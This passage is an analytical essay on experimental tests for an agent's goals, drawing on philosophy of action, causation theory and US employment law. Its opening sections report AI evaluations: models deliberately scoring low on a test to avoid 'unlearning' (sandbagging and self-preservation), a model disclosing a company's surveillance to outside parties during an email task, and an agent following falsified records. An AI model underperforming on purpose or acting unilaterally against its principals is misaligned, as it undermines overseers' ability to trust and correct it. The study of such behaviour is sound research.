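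A second apparent case of self-preservation also depended heavily on wording. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), gave DeepSeek's R1 an arithmetic test with a file stating that a model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" instead of being deployed. R1 could score close to 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence about determining whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the developers wanted a low score.

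The researchers removed that sentence and rewrote the file in two ways. In one version, they added a comment marking the passage about consequences as for developers only. In the other, they moved the passage to a list of past changes at the end, with a note that the policy still applied. R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to its rate when it had a reason to do well, and o3's fell from 31.6% to 0%.

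Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about what the user wanted fully explained the low scores. The results fit that view, but the edits also made the file longer and encouraged the models to disregard the passage about consequences. If a model disregards that passage, its behavior can't show whether it cares about the consequences. Removing only the misleading sentence would have been a cleaner test.

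*Why did my model do that?* (2026), by the same researchers, used neutral replacement text as a control. The model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed such concerns in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the rate fell to 0%, so the mere presence of a legal document did not prompt the disclosures. Disclosure rates were nearly identical whether or not the model mentioned that it might be in a test.

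Aditya and Gerson then varied who would receive the email, which changes what a disclosure can achieve. The model disclosed in 88% of runs when the recipient was the board, 29% when it was a reporter, 23% when it was a regulator and 11% when it was landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake matters and that public accountability was not the main motive. But changing the recipient also changes the model's other beliefs about the act. For example, telling a reporter about a company's problem might break a confidence, whereas telling the company's own board does not. Aditya and Gerson describe this as a general problem for such experiments, because it is hard to know what an edit to a prompt changes.

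### Swapping the scores

An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by rearranging information the agent already has instead of adding a sentence. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, do this with an agent's record of past actions and their results. Suppose the record shows that strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1, and the agent chooses A. It may have followed the scores, but it may also prefer the name "A" or pick whatever comes first in the record. Xu and colleagues separate these explanations with three changes:

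- *Outcome reassignment* swaps the scores, so that A has 0.1 and B has 0.9. An agent that follows the scores switches to B.
- *Pair transport* moves each strategy to a new place in the record together with its score. An agent that follows the scores still chooses A, but one that picks the first entry may switch.
- *Consistent renaming* gives the strategies new names in both the record and the list of options. An agent that follows the scores chooses the same strategy under its new name.

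In the hearth example, outcome reassignment is like telling the person that the stove gives light and the lamp gives heat, when the reverse is true. The person hears about the same two benefits as before, but each is attached to the other action. Pair transport and consistent renaming are the wording controls, because they alter the record without changing which score belongs to which action.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, on choices among four ways of selecting data to train a classifier. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers made two fresh calls with each version of the record. They measured how often choices differed between versions, then subtracted how often they differed between calls with the same version. If Astra chose A twice with the original record and B twice with the altered one,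 the result would be 1 − 0 = 1. If it instead chose A once and B once with the altered record, the choices would differ in half the comparisons between versions. They would also differ in one of the two pairs of calls with the same version, so the result would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Over 48 sets of records, this measure was 0.807 when the researchers swapped scores and 0 when they moved intact pairs or renamed the strategies consistently. Astra always chose the strategy with the highest average score in the record it saw. The figures were the same with meaningless labels instead of descriptive names, so Astra was not relying on what the names suggested. When the researchers hid the scores, renaming strategies with descriptive names changed some choices (0.125), but renaming those with meaningless labels had almost no effect.

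These results show that Astra's choices depended on which score belonged to which action, but not that Astra valued a high score for any further reason. A revaluation test would have to keep the record the same and change the value of a score, for example by telling Astra that lower scores were now better.

In a longer task, Astra started with eight recorded trials, ran three experiments of its own, and then submitted a final design. The table compares each altered record with the original, using the same corrected measure of disagreement for the first experiment and the final choice. Higher test scores are better.

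| Record | Change in first experiment | Change in final choice | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.618 |
| Scores swapped | 0.708 | 0.875 | 0.359 |
| Intact pairs moved | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.617 |
| Names changed consistently | −0.042 | −0.021 | 0.619 |

The three new experiments returned true results, but they did not make up for the false record. A simple procedure that tried three designs at random and submitted the best one on record also did worse with swapped scores (0.443, down from 0.610). In a debugging task with 24 faulty programs, swapping the scores of earlier patches changed Astra's first attempt in 60% of comparisons but its final patch in only 17%. This may be because trying a patch exposed the errors in the record.

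The swap changed what was recorded about the designs, but not how good they were. An observer who knew their true quality but not what was recorded would have seen Astra repeatedly pick poor designs, and might have concluded that it was not trying to get a high score. The geologist could make the same mistake after convincing the prospector that the valley has no gold. If the valley does have gold, the prospector's departure looks like indifference to it, although he is leaving to look for gold elsewhere.

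## Reasons, enabling conditions and background causes

Many things make a difference to what people do without being what they do it for. News about the gold made the prospector leave the valley, but a bad hangover might also have sent him home. Jealousy makes people spy on each other, drink makes them sing, and people who grew up with an open hearth are quicker to light fires. Nobody would do anything without oxygen. Each of these factors is a cause by Woodward's standard, because some intervention on it would change behaviour. A test that treated every such cause as a goal would mistake a person's upbringing for their purpose in lighting a fire.

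### Why Othello kills Desdemona

In Shakespeare's play, Iago convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the story to separate three things that people call a reason:

- A *normative reason* counts in favour of an action. Othello has none, because Desdemona has been faithful to him.
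- A *motivating reason* is the consideration in light of which the agent acts. Othello's is Desdemona's supposed infidelity.
- An *explanatory reason* helps explain why the agent acted. Othello's jealousy is one, and so is the fact that he believes Iago's story.

Some philosophers treat motivating and explanatory reasons as the same thing, since a reason that motivates an action can always explain it. Maria Alvarez and others distinguish them because a reason can explain an action without motivating it. Othello's jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona, but he does not think it counts in favour of killing her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, in which John punches Peter after learning that Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but his motivating reason is the betrayal itself.

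Asking what would have prevented the murder does not separate the two kinds of reason. Othello would not have killed Desdemona if he had believed her faithful, seen another way to defend his honour, or not cared about his reputation. Presumably he would not have killed her without the jealousy either. All of these made a difference, but only his honour was something he expected the killing to restore.

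Othello's goal is to restore his honour, which he thinks needs restoring because Desdemona has been unfaithful. The encyclopedia reserves the term "motivating reason" for considerations such as this supposed infidelity, so it does not apply the term to goals. The removal and guarantee tests are used to find the goal. Othello might come to believe that killing Desdemona would only disgrace him further (removal), or that his reputation was safe whatever he did (guarantee). If he wanted to kill her only for his honour, he would let her live in either case. Shakespeare gives him another purpose, "else she'll betray more men", which an observer could test by telling him that Desdemona was about to enter a convent.

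The tests can't pick out the infidelity, because nothing Othello does now could bring it about or prevent it. Anscombe called motives such as revenge and gratitude backward-looking for this reason. If John would not punch Peter after learning that Peter would feel nothing, we can infer that John wants to hurt Peter, but not that he wants to hurt him for the betrayal. An experimenter could convince John that the betrayal never happened and see whether he calms down. But that would show only that his belief in the betrayal makes a difference, as a good night's sleep might.

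In another respect, the tests include more than some philosophers would. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, argues that people act for a reason only if they take something to be a reason for what they do. A subliminal influence can help explain a choice, but the agent did not choose in light of it. Warren Quinn imagined someone with a brute disposition to turn on radios, who sees nothing good in having them on. If this person left alone broken radios and any radio about to come on by itself, a playing radio would pass both tests as a goal. By Schlosser's standard, though, the person is not acting for a reason. Passing the tests therefore shows what behaviour is directed at, but not that the agent thinks it worthwhile.

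### Changing the cause and changing the link

Changing a background cause can change behaviour, but behaviour does not depend on how the action would affect that cause. Wine is a background cause in the hearth example. Suppose the chimney loses half the heat, so that heat is worth 2 instead of 4. With the other invented figures unchanged, a fire is worth 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the person leaves the hearth unlit. One glass of wine does not change this. After three glasses, the person minds the trouble less, so it counts for 2 instead of 3. The fire is then worth 1, and the person lights it.

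Now suppose that sitting by a fire makes the wine wear off faster, and that the person does not care how fast it wears off. The table gives invented values for a fire in each case.

| Wine drunk | A fire does not affect how fast the wine wears off | A fire makes the wine wear off faster |
|---|---|---|
| One glass | 0 (no fire) | 0 (no fire) |
| Three glasses | 1 (fire) | 1 (fire) |

Drinking more wine changes what the person does, but changing whether a fire helps the wine wear off does not. The wine is therefore a background cause, and sobering up is not a goal. If the person valued sobering up at 2, the figures in the right-hand column would be 2 and 3. After one glass, the person would light a fire only if it helped the wine wear off.

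A factor can be a background cause of an action while a change in that factor is the action's goal. A jealous man may drink to dull his jealousy. The jealousy causes him to drink, and he would not drink if drinking no longer dulled the feeling. His upbringing can also be a background cause, but changing it can't be his goal, because nothing he does now will alter it.

Background causes can also change an agent's goals. Jealousy may make revenge attractive to a man who would otherwise have no interest in it. The tests will then correctly show that revenge is his goal when he is jealous and that it isn't when he is calm.

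### Fields, triggers and enablers

Philosophers have made other distinctions between what matters in an explanation and what is background. J. L. Mackie argued in 1965 that we look for causes within a *causal field*, a background that we take for granted when we ask the question. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, the field is his life, and the answer may be that he was near a source of radiation. If we ask why he developed it when others near the same source did not, the radiation is part of the field, and we have to look for something else about him.

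When we ask about an ordinary hearth fire, oxygen belongs to the causal field, and the tests also show that the fire is not for the sake of oxygen. But the causal field changes with the question, and people's views about what is normal also affect which cause they pick out, while the goal can stay the same. Suppose we ask why someone lit a fire tonight but not last night. The answer may be that they had no matches last night. They wanted warmth on both nights, so the wish for warmth belongs to the causal field for this question, even though the fire is still for warmth.

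In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguished a *triggering cause*, which sets off a process, from a *structuring cause*, which explains why that trigger has that effect. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause, and the electrician's wiring is the structuring cause. For someone who lights a fire at six o'clock out of habit, the clock is the triggering cause, and years of warm fires are the structuring cause.

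The tests classify the clock as a background cause. Setting it forward an hour would make the person light the fire earlier, but the person does not light the fire to affect the clock. Structuring causes are harder to classify, because Dretske thought that reasons explain behaviour as structuring causes. On his account, a rat presses a lever partly because pressing brought food in the past, and this history connected the sight of the lever to the movement. By that standard, warmth could still be the reason for the habitual fire. Under the tests, warmth is the reason only if the person would now respond to a change in the link between fire and warmth. The two standards give the same result for a rat that adjusts to what its lever does, but can differ for one that has practised so long that it keeps pressing even when it would refuse to eat the food.

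Jonathan Dancy's distinction between favourers and enablers, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), comes closest to the distinction between goals and their background. Suppose someone has promised to feed a neighbour's cat. The promise is a *favourer* because it counts in favour of feeding the cat. The fact that nobody forced the person to promise is an *enabler*, because the promise would not count in favour of feeding the cat without it, though this fact is not itself a reason to feed the cat. Dancy treats belief similarly when he explains action. Othello's belief that Desdemona is unfaithful allows her supposed infidelity to motivate him, but the belief is not part of what he holds against her.

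Suppose someone feeds a cat because they promised to. The promise is a favourer, a reason for feeding the cat, and the fact that it was made freely is an enabler, a condition that lets the promise count as a reason. The tests don't classify this enabler as a goal, because feeding the cat can't change how the promise was made. But the promise is also in the past, so the tests can't identify it as a favourer. At most they can show that the person wants to keep the promise or wants the cat fed. When an enabler is an effect of the action, different tests can give different results about whether it is a goal.

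### Kamm's party

*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) recounts a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Some people want to give a party to have fun. They know that it will leave a big mess, and would not give it if they had to clean up alone. But they expect their friends to feel indebted and therefore help. Kamm holds that the hosts give the party *because* their friends will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted.

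We can suppose that the hosts value fun at 5, the mess at −6, and having the friends clean it up at 6. Cleaning is worth nothing if there is no mess. The hosts give the party only if it is worth more than an evening without one, which is worth 0.

| Situation | Worth of giving the party | Worth of not giving it | Do they give it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 5 − 6 + 6 = 5 | 0 | Yes |
| The friends will not feel indebted | 5 − 6 = −1 | 0 | No |
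| The friends will feel indebted in any case | 5 − 6 + 6 = 5 | 0 | Yes |
| The party will be no fun | −6 + 6 = 0 | 0 | No |
| The hosts will have the fun in any case | 5 − 6 + 6 = 5 | 5 | No |

Fun passes both tests. The friends' indebtedness passes the removal test, because the hosts would cancel the party without it, but fails the guarantee test. If the friends already felt indebted, perhaps because the hosts had looked after their children all summer, the hosts would still need a party to have fun. The tests give different results for indebtedness because it is useful only for dealing with a mess that the party creates.

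Kamm argues that fun would be a sufficient reason for the party if the party made no mess. The mess is an objection to the party, and the friends' help removes that objection without becoming something the party is for. Pruss (2011), in *Reasons, intentions and explanation*, similarly holds that the absence of a lasting mess defeats a reason against giving the party but is not a reason for giving it. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) also separates effects that motivate an action from effects the agent intends. On its definition, an agent intends an effect only if the effect is the agent's end or the agent believes it is part of the causal sequence leading to that end. The friends' indebtedness does not help produce the fun, so it can motivate the hosts without being intended.

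Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, applies the argument to her Counterfactual Test, which counts an outcome as intended if its absence would give the agent at least some reason not to act, or to act differently. This test is more sensitive than the removal test and would, for example, count the light of an ordinary fire as intended, which the removal test misses.

Kamm thinks the Counterfactual Test sometimes indicates an intention where there is none. In her example, attackers bomb a military facility and expect civilians to die. Grief over their deaths will keep the community from rebuilding the facility quickly, and the raid would be pointless if the community rebuilt it at once. The attackers would therefore call off the raid if they expected no deaths. Kamm says the deaths help preserve what the bombing has already achieved, so the attackers need not be bombing in order to cause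 them.

She proposes a further test, in which the attackers find out after the raid that the civilians have survived. If the attackers would do nothing more to kill the civilians, even something easy, safe and undetectable, they did not intend the deaths. The party example raises a difficulty for this test. If the friends showed no sign of feeling indebted, the hosts could drop a hint, which would have a downside of 1 and could bring them help worth 6. On the invented figures alone, they would drop it. Hosts who refused would need some further objection to dropping hints, so their refusal might reflect good manners and be weak evidence of why they gave the party. Hosts who did drop a hint might also be forming a new plan after the original one failed.

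Liao gives a counterexample in the other direction. At a party, our mortal enemy asks us for a tray, and we notice that it contains nuts to which he is deathly allergic. We pass him the tray intending to kill him, but we would not try anything else if he decided not to eat. Our unwillingness to take further steps does not show that we did not intend his death.

Liao accepts that Kamm's description of the party is plausible, but rejects her use of it in the case of a runaway trolley on a looped track. Kamm argues that diverting the trolley stops it from hitting the five people from the front. The collision with the one person then deals with a new problem, that the trolley would otherwise come round and hit the five from behind. On this view, the collision resembles the friends' help, and the agent need not intend it. Liao replies that the agent wants the trolley not to hit the five at all,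 since nobody wants to save them only from being hit from the front.

The guarantee test supports Liao. It counts the collision as a goal, as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model, but not the friends' indebtedness.

There is still a case for counting the friends' indebtedness as a goal, because some ordinary means also pass the removal test and fail the guarantee test. Suppose a baby sleeps only in a room that is both warm and softly lit, and a fire would provide both heat and light. The person values the baby's sleep at 4 and the trouble of lighting a fire at −3, so lighting one is worth 1 overall. Without its heat, the fire would not help the baby sleep, and the person would not light it. Guaranteeing the heat alone would not replace the fire, because the room would still be dark. Only guaranteeing heat and light together would replace it, so they form a minimal set and both are goals.

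The party can have the same structure if we treat the guests' presence as a separate outcome. Suppose the friends feel indebted because the hosts invited them. If they turned up uninvited, the hosts would get the fun and the mess but no help, which is worth −1. If they turned up uninvited and felt indebted anyway, the hosts would get 5, the same as from giving the party. Neither their presence nor their indebtedness is enough alone, so the two form a minimal set. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the indebtedness is therefore a goal after all.

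This result depends on what makes the friends feel indebted. If they feel indebted because they came and enjoyed themselves, guaranteeing their presence also makes them feel indebted. Their presence is then enough on its own, so the minimal set no longer includes the indebtedness. A disagreement between the removal and guarantee tests therefore does not by itself show that an outcome is only an enabling condition. We also have to check whether the outcome is one of several things that the action supplies together.

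Pruss describes a case in which the possibility of an outcome matters but the outcome itself does not. Someone offers a person $100 for doing anything that might make a small lamp light up, so the person builds a circuit with a 60% chance of lighting it and presses the button. If they learned that the lamp was broken, they would not press, because nothing they did could then earn the money. The removal test would therefore wrongly count a lit lamp as a goal. But if someone else were going to light the lamp later anyway, the person would still press, because they would need to do so to get paid. The guarantee test thus distinguishes this offer from one of $100 for a lit lamp, however it came to be lit, since under that offer they could leave the button alone.

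### The climber who loses her grip

The removal and guarantee tests can both give the wrong answer when thinking about an outcome disturbs the agent. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. Someone might have two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one of them. Davidson held that they act on the one that causes the vacuuming. In 1973 he used the case of a climber to show that causing an action is not enough for a reason to explain it.

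In the philosopher Bill Brewer's version, an exhausted climber is holding her partner on a rope and desperately wants to be rid of the weight and danger. She suddenly realises that she could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens, and her partner falls. Her belief and desire caused her grip to loosen, and they gave her a reason to let go, but she did not let go for that reason. As Brewer puts it, the fact that they gave her a reason played no part in causing the fall. Philosophers call such a case a *deviant causal chain*.

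Her grip still depends on the link between letting go and relief. Suppose the rope is also tied to her harness, and she knows that opening her hand would not free her from the weight. The alarming thought never occurs to her, and she holds on. The same happens if rescuers are about to take the weight whatever she does. Relief therefore passes both tests, although she did not loosen her grip to get it. Repeating the trial would not help, because the same thought might unnerve her every time.

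The climber knows what letting go would do, unlike Louis, who ran over his uncle without recognising him. Ward and colleagues' subjective definition can avoid the mistake only because it applies to decisions, and she never decided to let go, which an observer who sees only her hand does not know.

Some deviant chains don't mislead the tests, because a test for goals has to establish what an action was for, not whether it succeeded in the way the agent planned. Davidson also discussed a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We may hesitate to say that the man killed his victim intentionally, but he did fire in order to kill him, and the tests would correctly find this goal.

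The climber is a problem because learning that letting go would bring relief can loosen her grip either through a decision or through her nerves. One remedy is to block the path through her nerves with a drug that steadies her. If she had taken it and held on despite the same thought and the same wish for relief, her nerves would explain the original fall. But an experimenter would think of this control only after suspecting her nerves, and the drug must not change how much she wants relief.

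Another remedy is to look at what happens during the action. Alston (1986), in *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions*, objects to the idea that a want and a belief start an action and then play no further part in it. People monitor and correct their actions as they go. Someone baking a cake or mowing a lawn does this throughout, and Alston thinks that even opening a refrigerator involves some guidance. If the rope snagged as the climber's hand opened, she would shake it free if she wanted to drop her partner, but not if she had merely lost her nerve. This check is less useful for very quick movements, which may be over before the agent can correct anything.

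### Varying the means and the manner

Christopher Peacocke developed a more general remedy in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), requiring that an agent's intention *differentially explain* the behaviour. Roughly, the laws connecting the two must make features of the behaviour a function of features of the intention, so that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. When someone reaches for a cup, the distance the hand travels depends on how far away the person takes the cup to be. The climber's case does not meet this requirement, because her nerves loosen her grip whether she is thinking of letting go completely or of paying out a little rope.

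We can turn this into a test for goals by changing which movement causes the outcome. The table gives the responses we would expect from two imaginary climbers who know what would release the rope.

| What would release the rope | A climber acting for relief | A climber who loses her nerve |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening her grip | Loosens her grip | Loosens her grip |
| Squeezing a clamp | Squeezes the clamp | Loosens her grip |
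| Pressing a pedal | Presses the pedal | Loosens her grip |
| Loosening her left hand but not her right | Loosens her left hand | Loosens both hands |

In Davidson's story, the two climbers cannot be told apart because nerves happen to produce the same movement that brings relief. If relief required a different movement, only the climber acting for relief would switch to it. Omission training changed the means in a similar way, and the pigeon kept pecking even when it could get food only by not pecking. The word "systematically" in the claim about goals therefore has to mean more than "repeatedly". The agent's behaviour has to change to suit each new link between action and outcome.

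A movement can match what the outcome requires across a few variations by coincidence. Suppose a heavier load takes a looser grip to release, and also frightens the climber more, which loosens her grip. Her grip would then vary with the load as releasing it requires, even though she never decides to let go. Making a pedal release the load instead would expose the coincidence, because fear would still loosen her hands. It is therefore better to vary the kind of movement required as well as its strength.

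Peacocke recognised that a neurophysiologist might read a person's intention, decide to carry it out, and stimulate the person's nerves to produce exactly the intended movement. The movement would match the intention however the intention varied, yet it seems to be the neurophysiologist's action. Peacocke therefore excluded causal chains that run through another person's intentions. This may exclude too much, because a patient with damaged nerves might rely on an assistant who faithfully passes on each signal, and it would be odd to deny that the patient moves their own arm. For a test of goals, the match still shows that the movement serves what the person wants, even if we disagree about whose action it is.

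An agent may also have the goal and still fail the stricter test. A climber who wants to drop her partner may not know how the clamp works, or may be too tired to press a pedal. The experimenter has to show separately that the climber can make the new movement and knows what it would do. If loosening her grip is the only thing she can do, the experimenter cannot vary the means and must instead steady the climber's nerves or watch how she responds when the rope snags.

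## Redundant goals: when each of several aims would be enough

So far, heat has been worth more than light to the person at the hearth. Suppose light is also worth 4, perhaps because the person likes to read in the evening. Heat is still worth 4, and making a fire still subtracts 3. With these invented figures, an ordinary fire is worth 4 + 4 − 3 = 5, and an unlit hearth is worth 0.

If a hood carries off the heat, a fire is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the person still lights it for the light. If a stove door hides the flames, a fire is again worth 1, and the person lights it for the heat. Guaranteeing one of the effects doesn't stop the person either. With the central heating on, lighting a fire is worth 5 and leaving the hearth unlit is worth 4, so the person lights one, and the same happens with the lamps on. An experimenter who changed only one effect at a time would conclude that the fire is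 for neither heat nor light, and might look for a third purpose that doesn't exist.

Changing both effects together corrects the mistake. A fire that gives neither heat nor light is worth −3. When the heating and the lamps are both on, a fire is worth 5 and an unlit hearth is worth 8. The person stops lighting fires in both cases. Heat and light are *redundant goals* because both are active and each is enough for the action. They form a minimal set because the person stops lighting fires when both are guaranteed, but not when only one is.

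Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner designed their definition of intention with redundant goals in mind. In one version of their story about Louis and the bomb, Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and Louis wants them both dead. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail is worth −200. We can add that planting the bomb carries a one-in-ten chance of jail, which lowers its expected value by 20. Planting it is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus is about to die of a heart attack anyway, planting it is still worth 80 and doing nothing is worth 50, so Louis plants it. The same is true if only Sibella is about to die. Testing one death at a time would therefore suggest that he intends neither. If both are about to die, doing nothing is worth 100, so he doesn't plant the bomb.

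Theorists of causation call the corresponding situation *overdetermination*. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) describes a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, each passes the "but for" test that lawyers use, because the forest would not have burned without it. If either was enough, neither passes, because the other would have burned the forest down anyway.

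Halpern's modified definition lets us change several factors together while holding other variables at their actual values. A set of factors is a cause if changing all of them could have prevented the result and changing only some of them could not. So when either the lightning or the match would have been enough, the two together are a cause, and each is *part of a cause*. Likewise, heat and light are together a cause of the person's decision, and each is part of that cause.

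Earlier versions of the definition counted the lightning as a cause by itself, because they let us suppose that nobody dropped a match, in which case the lightning made the difference. An experimenter can do the same at the hearth by first fitting the stove door, which blocks the light. The person still lights fires with the door on and stops only when the hood is added, so heat makes a difference once the light is gone. Kenton and colleagues' leave-one-out procedure detects the effect of heat this way. The two approaches pick out the same goals here and differ only in whether heat counts as a reason in its own right or as part of one.

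### Substitutes and complements

Heat and light together need not be worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Suppose the person lights a fire only to help a baby sleep, which is worth 4. If the baby will sleep in a room that is either warm or softly lit, heat and light are *substitutes*, so either one alone is worth the full 4 and having both adds nothing. If the baby needs both, as in the earlier example, they are *complements*, and one alone is worth nothing. An ordinary fire is worth 4 − 3 = 1 in either case.

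Each cell in the table lists the value of lighting a fire, the value of leaving the hearth unlit, and whether the person lights a fire, in that order.

| Intervention | Worths add up | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 0: yes | 1, 0: yes | 1, 0: yes |
| Remove heat only | 1, 0: yes | 1, 0: yes | −3, 0: no |
| Remove light only | 1, 0: yes | 1, 0: yes | −3, 0: no |
| Remove both | −3, 0: no | −3, 0: no | −3, 0: no |
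| Guarantee heat only | 5, 4: yes | 1, 4: no | 1, 0: yes |
| Guarantee light only | 5, 4: yes | 1, 4: no | 1, 0: yes |
| Guarantee both | 5, 8: no | 1, 4: no | 1, 4: no |

Suppose either a fire's warmth or its light is enough to put a baby to sleep. The baby's sleep is worth 4 to the agent, and lighting the fire takes away 3. If a hood blocks the warmth, the light still puts the baby to sleep, so the agent gains 4 − 3 = 1 and lights the fire. If the heating is already on, the baby sleeps without a fire, so lighting one would only lose the agent 3, and the agent doesn't light it. Removing one effect at a time therefore identifies neither warmth nor light as a goal, while guaranteeing one at a time identifies both.

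With complements, neither effect is any use without the other, so removing one finds both goals and guaranteeing one finds neither.

The two tests give different results because they compare the cost of the fire with different values of light. Removing heat shows whether light alone is worth the cost, while guaranteeing heat shows whether adding light to heat is worth it. If the values of heat and light simply add, light is worth 4 in both tests. If heat and light are substitutes, light is worth 4 alone and 0 when added to heat. If they are complements, light is worth 0 alone and 4 when added to heat.

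An experimenter who doesn't know how the goals combine should therefore try both removing and guaranteeing the outcomes, separately and together. If removing either outcome alone changes nothing and guaranteeing either alone stops the fires, the outcomes are probably substitutes. The reverse pattern suggests complements, although an enabling condition, such as the indebtedness of Kamm's party guests, can also produce it. Guaranteeing both outcomes is often easier than removing both. Heating and lamps are ordinary in a house, but a fire that gives neither heat nor light is so strange that the person might stop lighting it out of confusion.

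### Searching among many outcomes

The number of conditions needed for joint testing grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Ten outcomes form 1,023 sets, so removing and guaranteeing each set would take 2,046 conditions, with repeated trials in every one. There can also be many minimal sets. In one of Halpern's examples, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Eight supporters would have to switch sides for the candidate to lose, so no single vote makes the difference, but any of the 24,310 possible groups of eight supporters does.

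An experimenter can reduce the number of sets to test by first drawing the diagram and keeping only the outcomes that pass Ward and colleagues' chain-of-arrows condition. If four of the ten outcomes pass, only 15 sets remain. But this relies on the diagram being correct. If it left out the person's love of reading, the experimenter would wrongly exclude light.

Another way to run fewer tests is to test only the 175 sets with three or fewer goals. This assumes that no more than three goals are each enough for the action. Someone with four reasons for lighting a fire, each sufficient, would still light it after losing any three, so these tests would miss all four.

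Raising the cost of the action can make joint tests unnecessary. Suppose heat and light are each worth 4 and add up, and wood becomes so expensive that a fire costs 6. An ordinary fire is then worth 2, but a fire that lacks one of them is worth −2, so single removals find both goals. Single guarantees do too, because an unlit hearth in a warm room is worth 4, and lighting it would bring that down to 2. Any cost from 4 up to just under 8 would work. A higher cost doesn't help when removing one of two substitutes or guaranteeing one of two complements, because neither changes the worth of the fire at any price. The experimenter therefore still needs both removals and guarantees, and has to assume that the higher price doesn't change what the person wants from a fire.

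A fourth method removes all ten effects and then restores one at a time. If the person lights a fire that gives only heat, heat is enough by itself. This method resembles the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, shows that a definition based on this test picks out only single factors as causes.

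Removing all ten effects and then restoring them one at a time takes 11 conditions, and finds substitutes and independent goals that are each enough. Removing each effect on its own would also catch complements, and brings the total to 21 conditions. Even these 21 conditions miss all of Alice's reasons for giving to charity, because she still gives when any one of her three benefits is removed, and no single benefit is enough to persuade her. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) identifies factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient individually as a key challenge in explaining complex events.

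The experimenter would find some of Alice's reasons by restoring the effects cumulatively. This means removing every effect, then returning them one at a time and removing again any whose return makes her donate. Suppose helping people comes back first and she still doesn't donate. Returning either her friends' good opinion or the tax deduction would then make her donate, so both stay removed. Those two form a minimal set, but it omits helping people, which the experimenter would have to find by repeating the procedure in another order. The method also assumes that no effect counts against donating. If one did, returning it could stop her from donating for a reason unrelated to her goals.

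Sometimes measuring the behaviour in more detail is enough to reveal a redundant goal. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire model that could describe how intensely the fire burned, which may depend on whether it had one source or two. The lightning and the match then each count as a full cause. Similarly, someone who still lights a fire when the heating is on may build a smaller one. An experimenter who recorded only whether there was a fire would miss this change, though a person with only one size of grate might be unable to vary the fire's size.

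### Two reasons for a dismissal

American courts meet the same problem when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for a decision. The "reason" is usually a fact about the employee, such as her sex or something he said, rather than an outcome the employer hoped for. Dismissing the employee can't change that fact, so there is no action-outcome link to cut. A court instead asks what the employer would have done if the fact had been different or the employer had ignored it. But if either of two facts would have led to the dismissal on its own, changing one at a time leaves the decision the same, so the test misses both, as it does with heat and light.

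In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court considered the case of an untenured teacher who had phoned a radio station to tell it about a memorandum on how teachers should dress. He had also made an obscene gesture to two girls in the school cafeteria. The school board cited both incidents when it refused to rehire him. The trial court ordered the board to take him back because the call was constitutionally protected and had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision.

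The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning and set out a two-step test. The employee first has to show that the protected conduct was a motivating factor. The employer then escapes liability if it shows that it would probably have made the same decision without that conduct. Otherwise, the Court argued, making a protected call could leave an employee with a poor record better off than if he had done nothing.

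Suppose the board's objections to the call and to the gesture each weighed 4, and the drawback of replacing Doyle weighed 3. Either objection alone would then be enough. The board would have let him go even without the call, so it would win the case, but it would also have let him go without the gesture. The Court was deciding whether Doyle should get his job back, and it did not infer that the call was no part of the board's motive. The rule is more defensible as a way to decide whether he should be reinstated than as a way to discover why the board acted.

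*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) was a Supreme Court case about Ann Hopkins, the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which postponed her candidacy. Partners had complained that she was harsh with staff, and the trial judge found that these complaints were not a pretext. But one partner had called her "macho", and another had advised her to "walk more femininely" and wear make-up. The judge compared her with men who had become partners despite similarly poor interpersonal skills. Those men had other strengths that she lacked, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of her sex.

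Four justices held that once Hopkins proved that her sex had played a part, the firm could avoid liability by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without considering her sex. Its legitimate reason, "standing alone", had to be enough. These justices also recognised that a strict but-for test has difficulty with overdetermined events. If two forces are each enough to move an object, the test implies that neither moved it. Even so, their rule clears an employer whose lawful motive would have been sufficient. Justice O'Connor agreed, on narrower grounds, that the burden of proof should shift to the firm. She thought that the law required but-for causation, and that a firm that had knowingly given substantial weight to sex should bear the uncertainty about what it would otherwise have done.

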